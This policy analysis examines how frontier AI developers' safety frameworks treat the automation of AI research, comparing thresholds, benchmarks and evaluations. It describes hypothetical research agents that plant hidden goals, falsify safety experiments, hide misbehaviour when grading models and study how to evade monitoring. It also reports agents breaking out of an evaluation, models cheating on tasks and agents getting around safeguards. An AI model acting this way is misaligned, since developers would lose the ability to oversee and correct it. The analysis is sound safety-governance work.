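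They distinguish the dangers of handing research to AI from the dangers of rapid progress. In their account, the first kind begins when AI agents do most of a company's research, which they define as the point at which the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

The dangers of rapid progress require much more of AI agents, which would have to improve themselves or other systems, within about a year and with little human help, until those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Clymer and colleagues suggest this could happen through the feedback loop of self-improving research, or through a similar loop in which agents generate training data, learn from it and then generate better data. They call both "speculative hypotheses" and accept that neither may ever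 work.

#### Capabilities outrun testing

AI agents shorten the time between one model and the next, but safety testing doesn't speed up as much because some of it depends on people and laboratories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions wet-lab studies and outside experts among the methods for checking dangerous capabilities. As an example of a critical pace, OpenAI gives an improvement like that from its o1 model to o3 taking only four weeks, a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024.

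Suppose tests and new safeguards take ten weeks. At the old pace of about 20 weeks per generation, the developer finishes ten weeks before the next model arrives. At four weeks per generation, two newer models exist before it finishes with the first. The developer can keep each model from customers until testing is done, but its own agents may already be using the newest one to build the next. Harm occurs if a model has a dangerous ability that the developer has not yet found, and someone uses that ability or the model acts on its own.

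How far testing falls behind research depends on how much of the testing AI can also speed up. If automation shortened both by the same factor, testing wouldn't fall behind.

In September 2026 OpenAI gave its own account of this route. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company wrote that AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and that people could lose practical control over how AI develops. It added, "From here, AI could become more dangerous, less aligned". OpenAI's account is clear up to the loss of supervision, but the company doesn't explain how AI could then become a danger to people, so sceptics can still reasonably ask for that last step.

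#### Dangerous capabilities spread to more actors

A thief who steals an ordinary model needs skilled researchers to improve it. If the model can do AI research, the thief can use it to build more powerful systems without recruiting anyone. Clymer and colleagues also consider a model that copies itself onto the internet, acquires resources and keeps improving, becoming extremely dangerous only months or years later.

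Computing power is the weak point of this route. Clymer and colleagues define "little compute" as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and very few thieves could supply even a small fraction of that. The route is therefore most convincing for governments and large companies that already have data centres, or if self-improvement turns out to need little computing power. Clymer and colleagues also grant that wider access to AI could strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power, and are unsure which effect is larger.

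#### Research agents corrupt the systems they build

Suppose a company's research agents have acquired a goal that the company did not intend and doesn't know about. The agents could plant the goal in the training data they generate for the next model, falsify the experiments they run to check whether safety methods work, or fail to report bad behaviour when they grade other models. The next model could then inherit the goal, pass its tests and take over more of the research.

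Agents could also use the company's computers for unauthorised work, such as research on how to evade monitoring. Clymer and colleagues compare one version of this to Stuxnet, the malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. A rogue employee could misuse research agents in similar ways.

This route requires only that agents do a lot of the work and that people don't check it closely. It doesn't depend on research speeding up, so it is the clearest counterexample to the amplifier argument.

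There is some evidence that agents can break out of a developer's limits. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident makes the first steps of the route easier to believe, but the agents were not doing AI research at the time, and it doesn't show that a hidden goal can pass from one model to the next.

OpenAI has since added protections at the stage where this kind of harm would begin. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. In November OpenAI published separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains its models without internet access, and for research workloads it can stop a model's output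 within 35 seconds of an instruction.

#### Governments notice too late

The more time a government has between learning of a dangerous capability and malicious actors getting it, the better its defences work. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the British and American AI institutes tested models only before companies released them and had no way to track models used internally. If automated research quickly produced a new capability inside a company, officials could miss the chance to prepare defences or coordinate with other countries. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to tell their home governments promptly about potentially catastrophic risks that AI-accelerated research creates or worsens.

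### The routes under Meta's tests

The table below applies Meta's 2025 tests to each route. Meta published no such verdicts, so these are inferences from its wording.

| Route | Plausible | Catastrophic | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities outrun testing | Passes | Unclear: depends on what the tests miss | Passes | Unclear: the developer can stop and test, if it notices in time |
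| Dangerous capabilities spread | Unclear: theft is realistic, but cheap self-improvement afterwards is speculative | Passes, if the stolen model keeps improving | Unclear: depends on which models are already freely available | Passes: nobody can recall every copy |
| Research agents corrupt their successors | Passes | Unclear: depends on what the corrupted model can reach | Passes | Unclear: depends on whether anyone finds the flaw while a clean version exists |
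| Governments notice too late | Unclear: depends on officials' decisions | Fails alone: it removes a defence and causes no harm itself | Unclear: governments can be slow without AI | Fails alone: earlier disclosure is a feasible remedy |

The two routes that pass on plausibility do so because a developer can rehearse part of each now, without a superhuman AI. It can run its testing programme on a much shorter schedule and see what it would miss. It can also set up a mock research project, give a model an opportunity to falsify an experiment, and watch what the model does.

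Even so, someone following Meta's 2025 procedure exactly might never have looked for the corruption route. Meta defined threat modelling as the study of how threat actors could use a model to produce harm, and the corruption route may involve no human attacker.

The net new test could also miss a model that can automate AI research if a rival's model already can. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, reads Meta's "existing tools and resources" as including other companies' frontier models. The Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross the threshold but together add a lot. AI research automation seems especially prone to this, because each model may speed up work on the next by only a modest amount. The 2026 version of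 Meta's framework partly fixes this by comparing the harm with what people could do without general-purpose AI.

### The hardest test

A developer could most easily exclude AI research automation from its safety framework by arguing that it is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Research speeds up over months, and a company can slow it down again by taking its agents off the work. NVIDIA's scoring formula has a similar bias because it gives more points to sudden harms.

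But Meta's test applies to outcomes, not to the speed of research. A terrorist group also needs time to make a biological weapon, yet Meta lists such weapons because their effects would be swift or hard to reverse once someone used them. If Meta treated AI research automation the same way, its inclusion would depend on whether the disaster it led to would be swift or hard to reverse.

This makes it difficult to argue for including AI research automation. If the disaster is a biological attack, it passes the test, but Meta already lists biological attacks, so the amplifier argument applies again. If the outcome is that a developer no longer knows what its models can do, it is new to the list, but it develops gradually and the developer can often repair it by stopping to test. Permanent loss of control avoids both problems, since neither of Meta's 2025 categories covered it and it is irreversible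 by definition. But it has the least detailed account of how people would then be harmed. When Meta adopted loss of control in 2026, it openly assumed that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

The Frontier Model Forum's reason for the test is that risks of this kind typically come without adequate warning signs, so developers may not have time to react. On that point, Clymer and colleagues give sceptics some support, because they think growing automation is "unlikely to catch developers off guard". A company can measure how much of its code agents write or how long a task they can finish.

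However, they estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it in only six months. A company could therefore see the change clearly and still not have time to respond. If the test is meant to pick out risks that developers can't handle by reacting, a short warning should count for much less than a long one.

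### OpenAI's criteria and the Forum's

OpenAI is the best comparison because it adapted Meta's criteria and reached a different answer. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would track capabilities only if they created a risk that was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It acknowledged in a footnote that Meta's framework had partly informed this list. OpenAI made AI self-improvement one of its three Tracked Categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. It sets thresholds and prepares safeguards for each category.

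The framework was still in use until at least September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting it, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's cybersecurity threshold to a new model.

The Frontier Model Forum's list is looser. It describes features that make a risk especially suitable for a framework, without requiring a risk to have all of them. It also states that a pathway can be credible even if the harm is unlikely.

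| | Meta, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | A causal pathway with a scenario that Meta can simulate | A causal pathway that frontier AI enables | A credible pathway |
| Severity | Devastating and large in scale | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
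| Comparison for new harm | Existing tools and resources | Tools such as those of 2021, without frontier AI | Existing tools, such as search engines |
| Speed | Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible |
| Measurement | No separate test | Tests must closely track the potential for harm | No separate feature |
| Place of AI research automation | Enabling capability | Tracked Category | An example of dangerous autonomous behaviour |

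The Forum says, much as the amplifier argument does, that fully automating AI research could shorten the time available for dealing with *other* risks and let AI outpace governance. It still lists research automation among the three domains on which it sees an emerging consensus. Not all its members had acted on that consensus. The Forum says only that each member's framework covers at least two of the three domains, and Meta's covered the two other than research automation.

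### Criteria or judgement

The hardest test is worded almost identically in OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks, so its wording can't explain why the two companies disagreed. OpenAI's criteria are also stricter in one respect, since they require a risk to be measurable. Whether AI self-improvement meets that requirement is in dispute. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's highest threshold can't be measured, partly because the company never defines a "generational improvement" in operational terms.

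OpenAI also judged the threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replicating AI too immature for the framework's first tier, so it put both in a second tier called Research Categories. It dropped persuasion from the framework because persuasion didn't fit the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi called the argument for dropping it "entirely unpersuasive", which shows that the criteria leave room for disagreement.

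OpenAI intended that second tier partly for capabilities that pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against other risks, which is close to a definition of an amplifier. It could have put AI self-improvement there, but chose to track it fully.

OpenAI justified including self-improvement in its framework by saying that it presents a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk" of rapid, hard-to-track acceleration. One of its criteria requires the harm to be inevitable or immediate, but OpenAI claimed only that the risk was "potentially" irremediable. It also described the consequences as hard to predict, although its first criterion requires an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm. OpenAI seems to have interpreted its criteria generously because it thought the risk was important.

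Some differences in the rules probably mattered too. OpenAI asks whether a capability creates a risk, so it can assess AI research automation from the start. Meta began with catastrophic outcomes and included only those that result directly from a model. An analyst who works backwards from a cyberattack will usually identify hacking skills long before considering the model that helped design the AI that carried out the attack. The Frontier Model Forum says effective threat modelling typically starts both from possible disasters and from what models can do.

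Meta kept the four tests in 2026, with a small change to "net new", and still listed autonomous AI research as an enabling capability for loss of control, so the tests were not what had kept AI research automation out in 2025. The omission is better explained by where Meta began its search and by what it counted as a direct harm. A careful reader applying the four tests in 2025 could have either included or excluded AI research automation, and Meta never said which outcome it had considered or which test that outcome had failed.

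## The claim that no threshold can be measured

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. A developer could accept that AI research automation leads to harm and still leave it out of its framework because no test would show when to act. No developer has given this as its reason. Cohere comes closest, since it limits its assurance work to what it can measure or observe today, but it applies that limit to risks in general. Outside critics of OpenAI's threshold make the argument in more detail, but they want a better threshold rather than none.

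The objection combines a false claim, that nobody has written a threshold for AI research automation, with a partly true one, that nobody can reliably test whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Six developers have written one. The claim about testing is more true of some thresholds than of others, and it is also partly true of the thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### The thresholds developers have written

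The written thresholds describe AI that does the work of researchers, a given increase in the pace of AI progress, or automation of the whole process. Some developers use more than one.

| Developer | Does researchers' work | Speeds up progress | Automates the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Doubles the rate of progress | |
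| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: equals a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Replaces any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | Progress well above historical rates | |
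| Microsoft (February 2026) | | | The highest level of "advanced autonomy" |
| Amazon (2025) | Replaces human researchers | | Automates research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risk |

Magic's position is less clear. The company calls its capability levels "high-level" and "illustrative" in the passage that METR quotes, and it left the detailed tests for later.

Full automation is the easiest of these thresholds to judge at present, because people still direct the work everywhere. According to Business Today, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". But this threshold can be crossed too late to help, because a company could be making progress several times faster than before while its staff still chose the research questions.

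Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed wording. It treats the threshold as met if Anthropic's models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

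Anthropic illustrates what "double" means with a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The same example shows how high this bar is. Suppose AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, while computing power still grows threefold. To reach 81, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year, which would take three years at the old pace (3 × 3 × 3). AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace overall. Anthropic's earlier wording left some doubt about whether the test concerns the capabilities of AI systems or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it concerns capabilities.

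### OpenAI's one-fifth rule

OpenAI's rule looks more exact than Anthropic's because it includes a number of weeks. Its example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 in only four weeks. That is meant to be a fifth of the time an equivalent step took in 2024, which implies a baseline of 20 weeks.

It is less clear where the 20 weeks come from. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. These dates allow at least three baselines:

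| Interval | Length | One-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of o1 to announcement of o3 | 14 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Release of o1 to release of o3 | 19 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| Preview of o1 to release of o3 | 31 weeks | 6.2 weeks |

OpenAI's example fits the middle row best. But a company producing a new generation every five weeks would cross the line by the last count and stay below it by the other two. It would also have to decide which of its small, frequent updates count as a generation. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also objects that OpenAI has no way to compare releases and doesn't specify how long "several months" is.

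OpenAI's threshold requires the faster pace to be sustainable for several months. If "several" means three, a developer would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, or about three generations of models, before the rule applied. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, another version of the same critique, argues that the leading indicator also comes too late, because by then the model already does AI research better than the best humans.

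OpenAI has a lower threshold, High, but it doesn't fully make up for this delay. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but only a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well. Critical therefore matters most for research that a company automates before any release.

### What the available tests measure

Developers and evaluators use four kinds of evidence about AI research automation: task benchmarks, time horizons, staff reports, and the measured pace of progress.

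**Task benchmarks** give a model a piece of research engineering and score the result. In RE-Bench, which METR built, an agent receives partly written code, limited computing power and a goal similar to a real machine learning problem, then works alone, changing the code and checking its score. Wijk, Lin and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2024, had 61 human experts attempt the same seven tasks. Whether the AI agents outscored the experts depended on the time allowed. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

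MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in the same year, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning models. An agent trains a model for each competition, and the benchmark compares its result with the human leaderboard. The best agent at launch, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions.

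Both benchmarks leave out much of what researchers do, because someone else has chosen the problem and a program can score the answer. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model could pick a promising research direction or notice that an expensive experiment was misleading. A very low score is more informative, because a model that can't finish these tasks probably can't run a laboratory either.

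**Time horizons** combine the results from many tasks into one length of time. METR times skilled people on tasks of different lengths, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. This gives a threshold an intuitive unit. The critics of OpenAI's rule propose that a developer halt when a model's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation.

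METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, show a difficulty with this. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A model can cheat by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Counting those runs as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

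The proposed limit of two months of full-time work is about 340 hours. On the lowest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol can handle about a day and a half of work, far below that limit. The highest estimate has no upper bound, so the model could already have passed the limit. An independent evaluator would have the same problem unless the rule also specified how to score cheating.

Staff reports are easy to collect and cover the parts of research that benchmarks miss, but METR has found such surveys unreliable. Companies can instead count how much they use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure is easy to track from month to month, but it measures effort, so a day an agent spends on a failed experiment counts as much as a day on which it finds a better training method.

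**The measured pace of progress** comes closest to what Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's later estimate is inconclusive because its confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the threshold of 2.

More data would narrow the interval but would not settle which baseline to use. Anthropic's rule defines the baseline as the fastest extended progress *without* significant help from AI. During METR's baseline period, which ended in October 2025, AI tools were already doing some of the coding. If they helped much, the true baseline is lower and the acceleration larger. METR warned of an error in the opposite direction, that progress in its baseline period was unusually slow. Nobody knows the size of either error.

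### Why sound measures can disagree

Even without cheating or uncertain baselines, the measures would give different results because they measure different things. The speed-up formula in Amdahl's law shows this for two hypothetical companies. Company A hands 26% of its research work entirely to AI, which does it in almost no time. The remaining 74% takes as long as before, so research goes 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Company B hands no work entirely to AI, but its staff do 80% of their work twice as fast with AI's help, so its research goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.67 times as fast.

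A count of fully automated tasks would put Company A well ahead, at 26% against zero. A survey of how much work involves AI would put Company B ahead, at 80% against 26%. Company B is in fact moving faster, even though no researcher there has been replaced. (The 26% matches the share of research that Claude leads in Anthropic's index, but people supervise that work, so 1.35 is not an estimate for Anthropic.)

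The formula also shows how far apart the written thresholds are. A company that speeds up by removing work must remove half of it to go twice as fast, and at least 80% to go five times as fast, as in OpenAI's rule. If AI only doubles the speed of the tasks it helps with, the company reaches a twofold speed-up only if AI helps with every task.

The formula simplifies real research. Staff who save time may run more experiments instead of finishing sooner, and those experiments compete for the same chips. The formula also measures how fast a company works, and faster work does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. Still, a developer that publishes the share of its tasks that are automated has not yet shown how close it is to a threshold written as a rate.

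### Amazon's test of Nova Premier

Amazon, a developer outside the leading three, has tested a model against its threshold. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues) describes how the company assessed what was then its most capable model on all three risks in its safety framework.

Krishna and colleagues first tested Nova Premier's ability to automate AI research on RE-Bench. In one task, the agent had to repair a deliberately corrupted part of a language model. Nova Premier worked out the damaged model's size from a series of error messages, but then submitted a version that crashed the scoring program. In another task, it had to rebuild a model using only a short list of permitted operations. It succeeded after several attempts, but the result was no better than the model it had started from. They concluded that Nova Premier could plan and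 debug but couldn't combine these skills to carry out a complete research project.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of Nova Premier worked together or competed on a research goal, with access to realistic tools. Other AI models judged whether the agents behaved unsafely, for example by getting around safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier agents, compared with 17.4% for its predecessor, Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed the threshold.

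METR, an outside organization, then reviewed the evidence. It rescored the submissions for six RE-Bench tasks and found that each one either didn't work or performed well below the reference solution. It agreed that Nova Premier had not crossed Amazon's threshold and thought that better prompting or modest extra training was unlikely to change this. However, Amazon's content filters had been running during the simulations, so METR recommended repeating some of the tests with the filters off, in case the filters had hidden what the model could do.

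The evaluation shows that a company in Amazon's position can test for AI research automation with a public benchmark, its own simulations and an outside reviewer. But it was an easy case, because Nova Premier was so far below full automation that nobody needed to know exactly where the threshold was. Krishna and colleagues give no RE-Bench score that would have crossed it. The judges in the simulations also scored how safely the model behaved, although the threshold concerns what a model *can* do. The share of flagged agents nearly doubled from one model to the next, and it isn't clear what share would have changed Amazon's decision.

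Behaviour is still worth measuring, because tests of speed would miss research agents that corrupt the systems they build. Under the heading "uncontrolled AI R&D", the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests whether agents pick up unsafe shortcuts as their memory grows, and whether they create or reuse malicious tools. It doesn't measure whether they speed up research, so two developers could both report results on AI research automation and have no measurement in common.

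### Biological and cyber thresholds have similar problems

If imprecise measurement were a good reason to leave out AI research automation, it would also be a reason to leave out the risks that most frameworks include. The same Amazon report allows a direct comparison between the two.

No tester can check directly whether a model has reached Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons, since that would mean letting a non-expert make such a weapon. Instead, the firm Nemesys Insights put 120 biology questions to Nova Premier and asked experts to grade the replies. The model answered 78 of the questions directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely refuse. The experts gave those direct answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing the threshold. This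 was a judgement about what someone might do with the answers, and no score marked the point at which they would become sufficient.

Amazon's filters may also have hidden some of Nova Premier's ability in the cyber tests, much as METR warned about the research simulations. These tests look more objective, since a model either breaks into the test system or fails. Nova Premier showed more knowledge of security than Nova Pro but solved no more of the 40 practical challenges. In one of them, a content filter stopped it before it had finished writing the attack.

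OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that cyber thresholds can also be disputed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company's models appeared to have reached its Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. After more tests, OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra did meet it, which the company took to mean that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

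| Risk | What testers can observe | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Knowledge, and help with laboratory procedures | Whether a novice could go on to make and use a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Whether an attack works on a test system | Whether it would work against well-defended targets |
| AI research automation | Whether a model completes research tasks, and how fast a company's models improve | How much of the improvement AI caused |

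AI research automation is easier to test than help with biological weapons in one respect. A developer can give a model real research to do and see what it produces, but can't test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon by letting the novice make a real one. Anthropic's policy covers automated research in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the others.

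The measurement objection is strongest against thresholds written as a rate of progress, and quite weak against thresholds for what a model can do by itself. A single successful attack can establish a cyber capability, but to show that AI has doubled the pace of progress, a developer needs months of data and an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

### Acting when the tests are inconclusive

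A developer can act when it can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, even if it doesn't know that the model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold at the time, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have required a similar analysis, so Anthropic did much of the required work without waiting for a clear answer.

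The weakness of this approach is that the company still judges itself. Anthropic says in its current policy that it can't yet describe in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, but concedes that they may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It suggests that earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. For example, a developer could check a benchmark score or the share of work that is automated every month, and start the harder assessment once that measure crosses the threshold.

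OpenAI has also argued for common measures. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI thinks a model's capability is getting harder to determine, because a model can outperform people in some areas and be difficult to evaluate in others. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a proposal for shared international measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement, with rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. OpenAI intended these as technical standards that governments could choose to adopt, not as a licensing system.

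On 30 November OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI regards perplexity as the nearest thing to a model's "IQ" and suggests combining it with other tests. Perplexity changes gradually, so a developer can follow it during training. But a model could become much better at long research projects without predicting text any better, and somebody would still have to decide which value was dangerous.

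OpenAI accepts that a measure of intelligence can't show whether people are still in control, so its first proposed condition for passing a threshold is that the developer can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. This seems a promising way around the measurement problem, because developers would rely partly on showing what they can see instead of only on predicting what a model will do. The condition would also apply to a company whose research had not sped up at all.

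### Cohere's release test

It isn't enough for a threshold to be measurable. Cohere's "bright line" for releasing models is a rule against significant regressions. Cohere can apply the rule to every release, using tests such as BOLD, a public benchmark for biased language, but checking for regressions doesn't show whether a model has gained a new ability.

Comparing a new model with an old one is also a recognised way to test for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls it a relative capability assessment. In this assessment, a developer can infer that a new model is safe if it is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, the developer has to apply similar ones. Cohere's rule works in the opposite direction, since a model passes if it performs at least as well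 as its predecessor.

Amazon reported that Nova Pro solved 10% of the problems, and Nova Premier 23%, on a benchmark that asks models to find and correct mistakes in biological laboratory procedures. Under the Forum's method, that increase would be a reason to investigate further, whereas under Cohere's it would count as an improvement.

Reversing the comparison would solve only part of the problem. The Forum warns that models sometimes gain qualitatively new abilities, such as using a computer or reasoning at length, which may need separate assessment even if the model scores lower on standard benchmarks. Cohere would also have to add a test of AI research ability to its list, because a company can't detect a change in an ability it has never tested.

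Cohere wouldn't need to solve the hard measurement problems to show that its models are below a threshold. The Forum says a relative assessment can usually establish that a model behind the frontier hasn't reached one. Cohere could run its models on RE-Bench or a similar benchmark and compare them with a stronger model that outside reviewers had already judged to be well below the threshold. If Cohere's model scored clearly lower, the company would have a measurable reason for taking no further action on AI research automation, and it could repeat the test with each release.

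## The claim that it is a problem for the leading laboratories

A developer might not test for AI research automation if it thought that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind needed to worry about it. No developer has said this outright, but NVIDIA, Cohere and IBM have each published a document that could imply some version of it. NVIDIA's suggests that the company's models aren't capable enough, Cohere's that its customers use AI for other things, and IBM's that IBM isn't the kind of company that needs to worry about it.

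### What NVIDIA, Cohere and IBM wrote

When Simkin and colleagues wrote that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA", they were describing the company's general position, not explaining why they left out any particular risk. Their statement also depends on an unusually narrow definition. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". NVIDIA's definition is almost identical but leaves out "match", so a model that only equals the most advanced ones counts as frontier under the Seoul definition but not under NVIDIA's. If one of its models does show frontier capabilities before deployment, NVIDIA plans at first to let only essential staff access the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

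Cohere calls its models "cutting-edge" and bases its argument on who uses them, not on being behind the leading laboratories. It writes that "we prioritize mitigating risks most salient to enterprises". Its customers use the models for tasks such as customer support, managing supply chains and analysing legal agreements. Cohere adds that the same models would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot. It never applies this reasoning to AI research automation, but it could easily argue that banks and retailers don't build frontier AI models, so a company that sells to them needn't worry about customers automating that work.

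IBM's position is the least clear. It signed the Seoul commitments and responded with *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) rather than a safety framework. IBM calls AI "a tool that performs according to how it is developed, trained, tuned, and used", and describes its clients as "government and corporate entities". It doesn't mention AI research automation or claim to be behind the frontier. Its wording could suggest that it sees itself as an ordinary business supplier to which such risks don't apply, though it hasn't said so. That description would fit IBM badly, because it trains its own Granite models, runs an AI laboratory with MIT, and in 2024 launched InstructLab with Red Hat, an open-source project for improving language models through many small contributions.

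The argument about capability is the one that most needs testing, and it has three premises:

1. The danger arises only in the most capable models.
2. This developer's models stay behind them.
3. The developer will have enough warning before it catches up.

### How far behind other developers are

The best public figures on how closely other companies follow the leaders are for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that, on its Capabilities Index, the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

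The true lag could be longer. Epoch put the average gap at 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The gap can therefore look twice as long, depending on how one converts points into time. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

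Other tests cover narrower abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. When GLM-5.2 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network by itself, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

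The gap between open-weight and closed models may have widened. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that closed models had made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity in October. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models but did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

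None of these tests measures AI research, and AISI says that its results can't be extended to other abilities. The tests also don't show how far behind Cohere, IBM or NVIDIA is. They show how closely a capable follower can trail the leaders, but the strongest open-weight models in early 2026 came from Chinese companies, and a company with weaker models could be well over a year behind.

However, Epoch's data include two developers that give AI research automation no category of its own. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, level with OpenAI's o3. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact order means little. Neither company has tried to argue that AI research automation is a problem only for companies far ahead of it, and with these scores that would be hard to argue.

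### Catching up between reviews

Even a company that stays behind gets a useful warning only if the gap is long enough. Suppose a developer is four months behind the leaders and reviews its safety framework every January. Just after one review, the leaders build a model that can do most of their research. The developer's own models reach the same level in May, but it doesn't review the framework again until the following January, eight months later.

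In this worst case, the time without a review is the review interval minus the lag:

| Evidence for the lag | Lag in months | Months at the leaders' earlier level before the next yearly review |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6, on Epoch's index | 2 | 10 |
| Best open-weight models, on Epoch's index | 4 | 8 |
| Cybersecurity, from AISI | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
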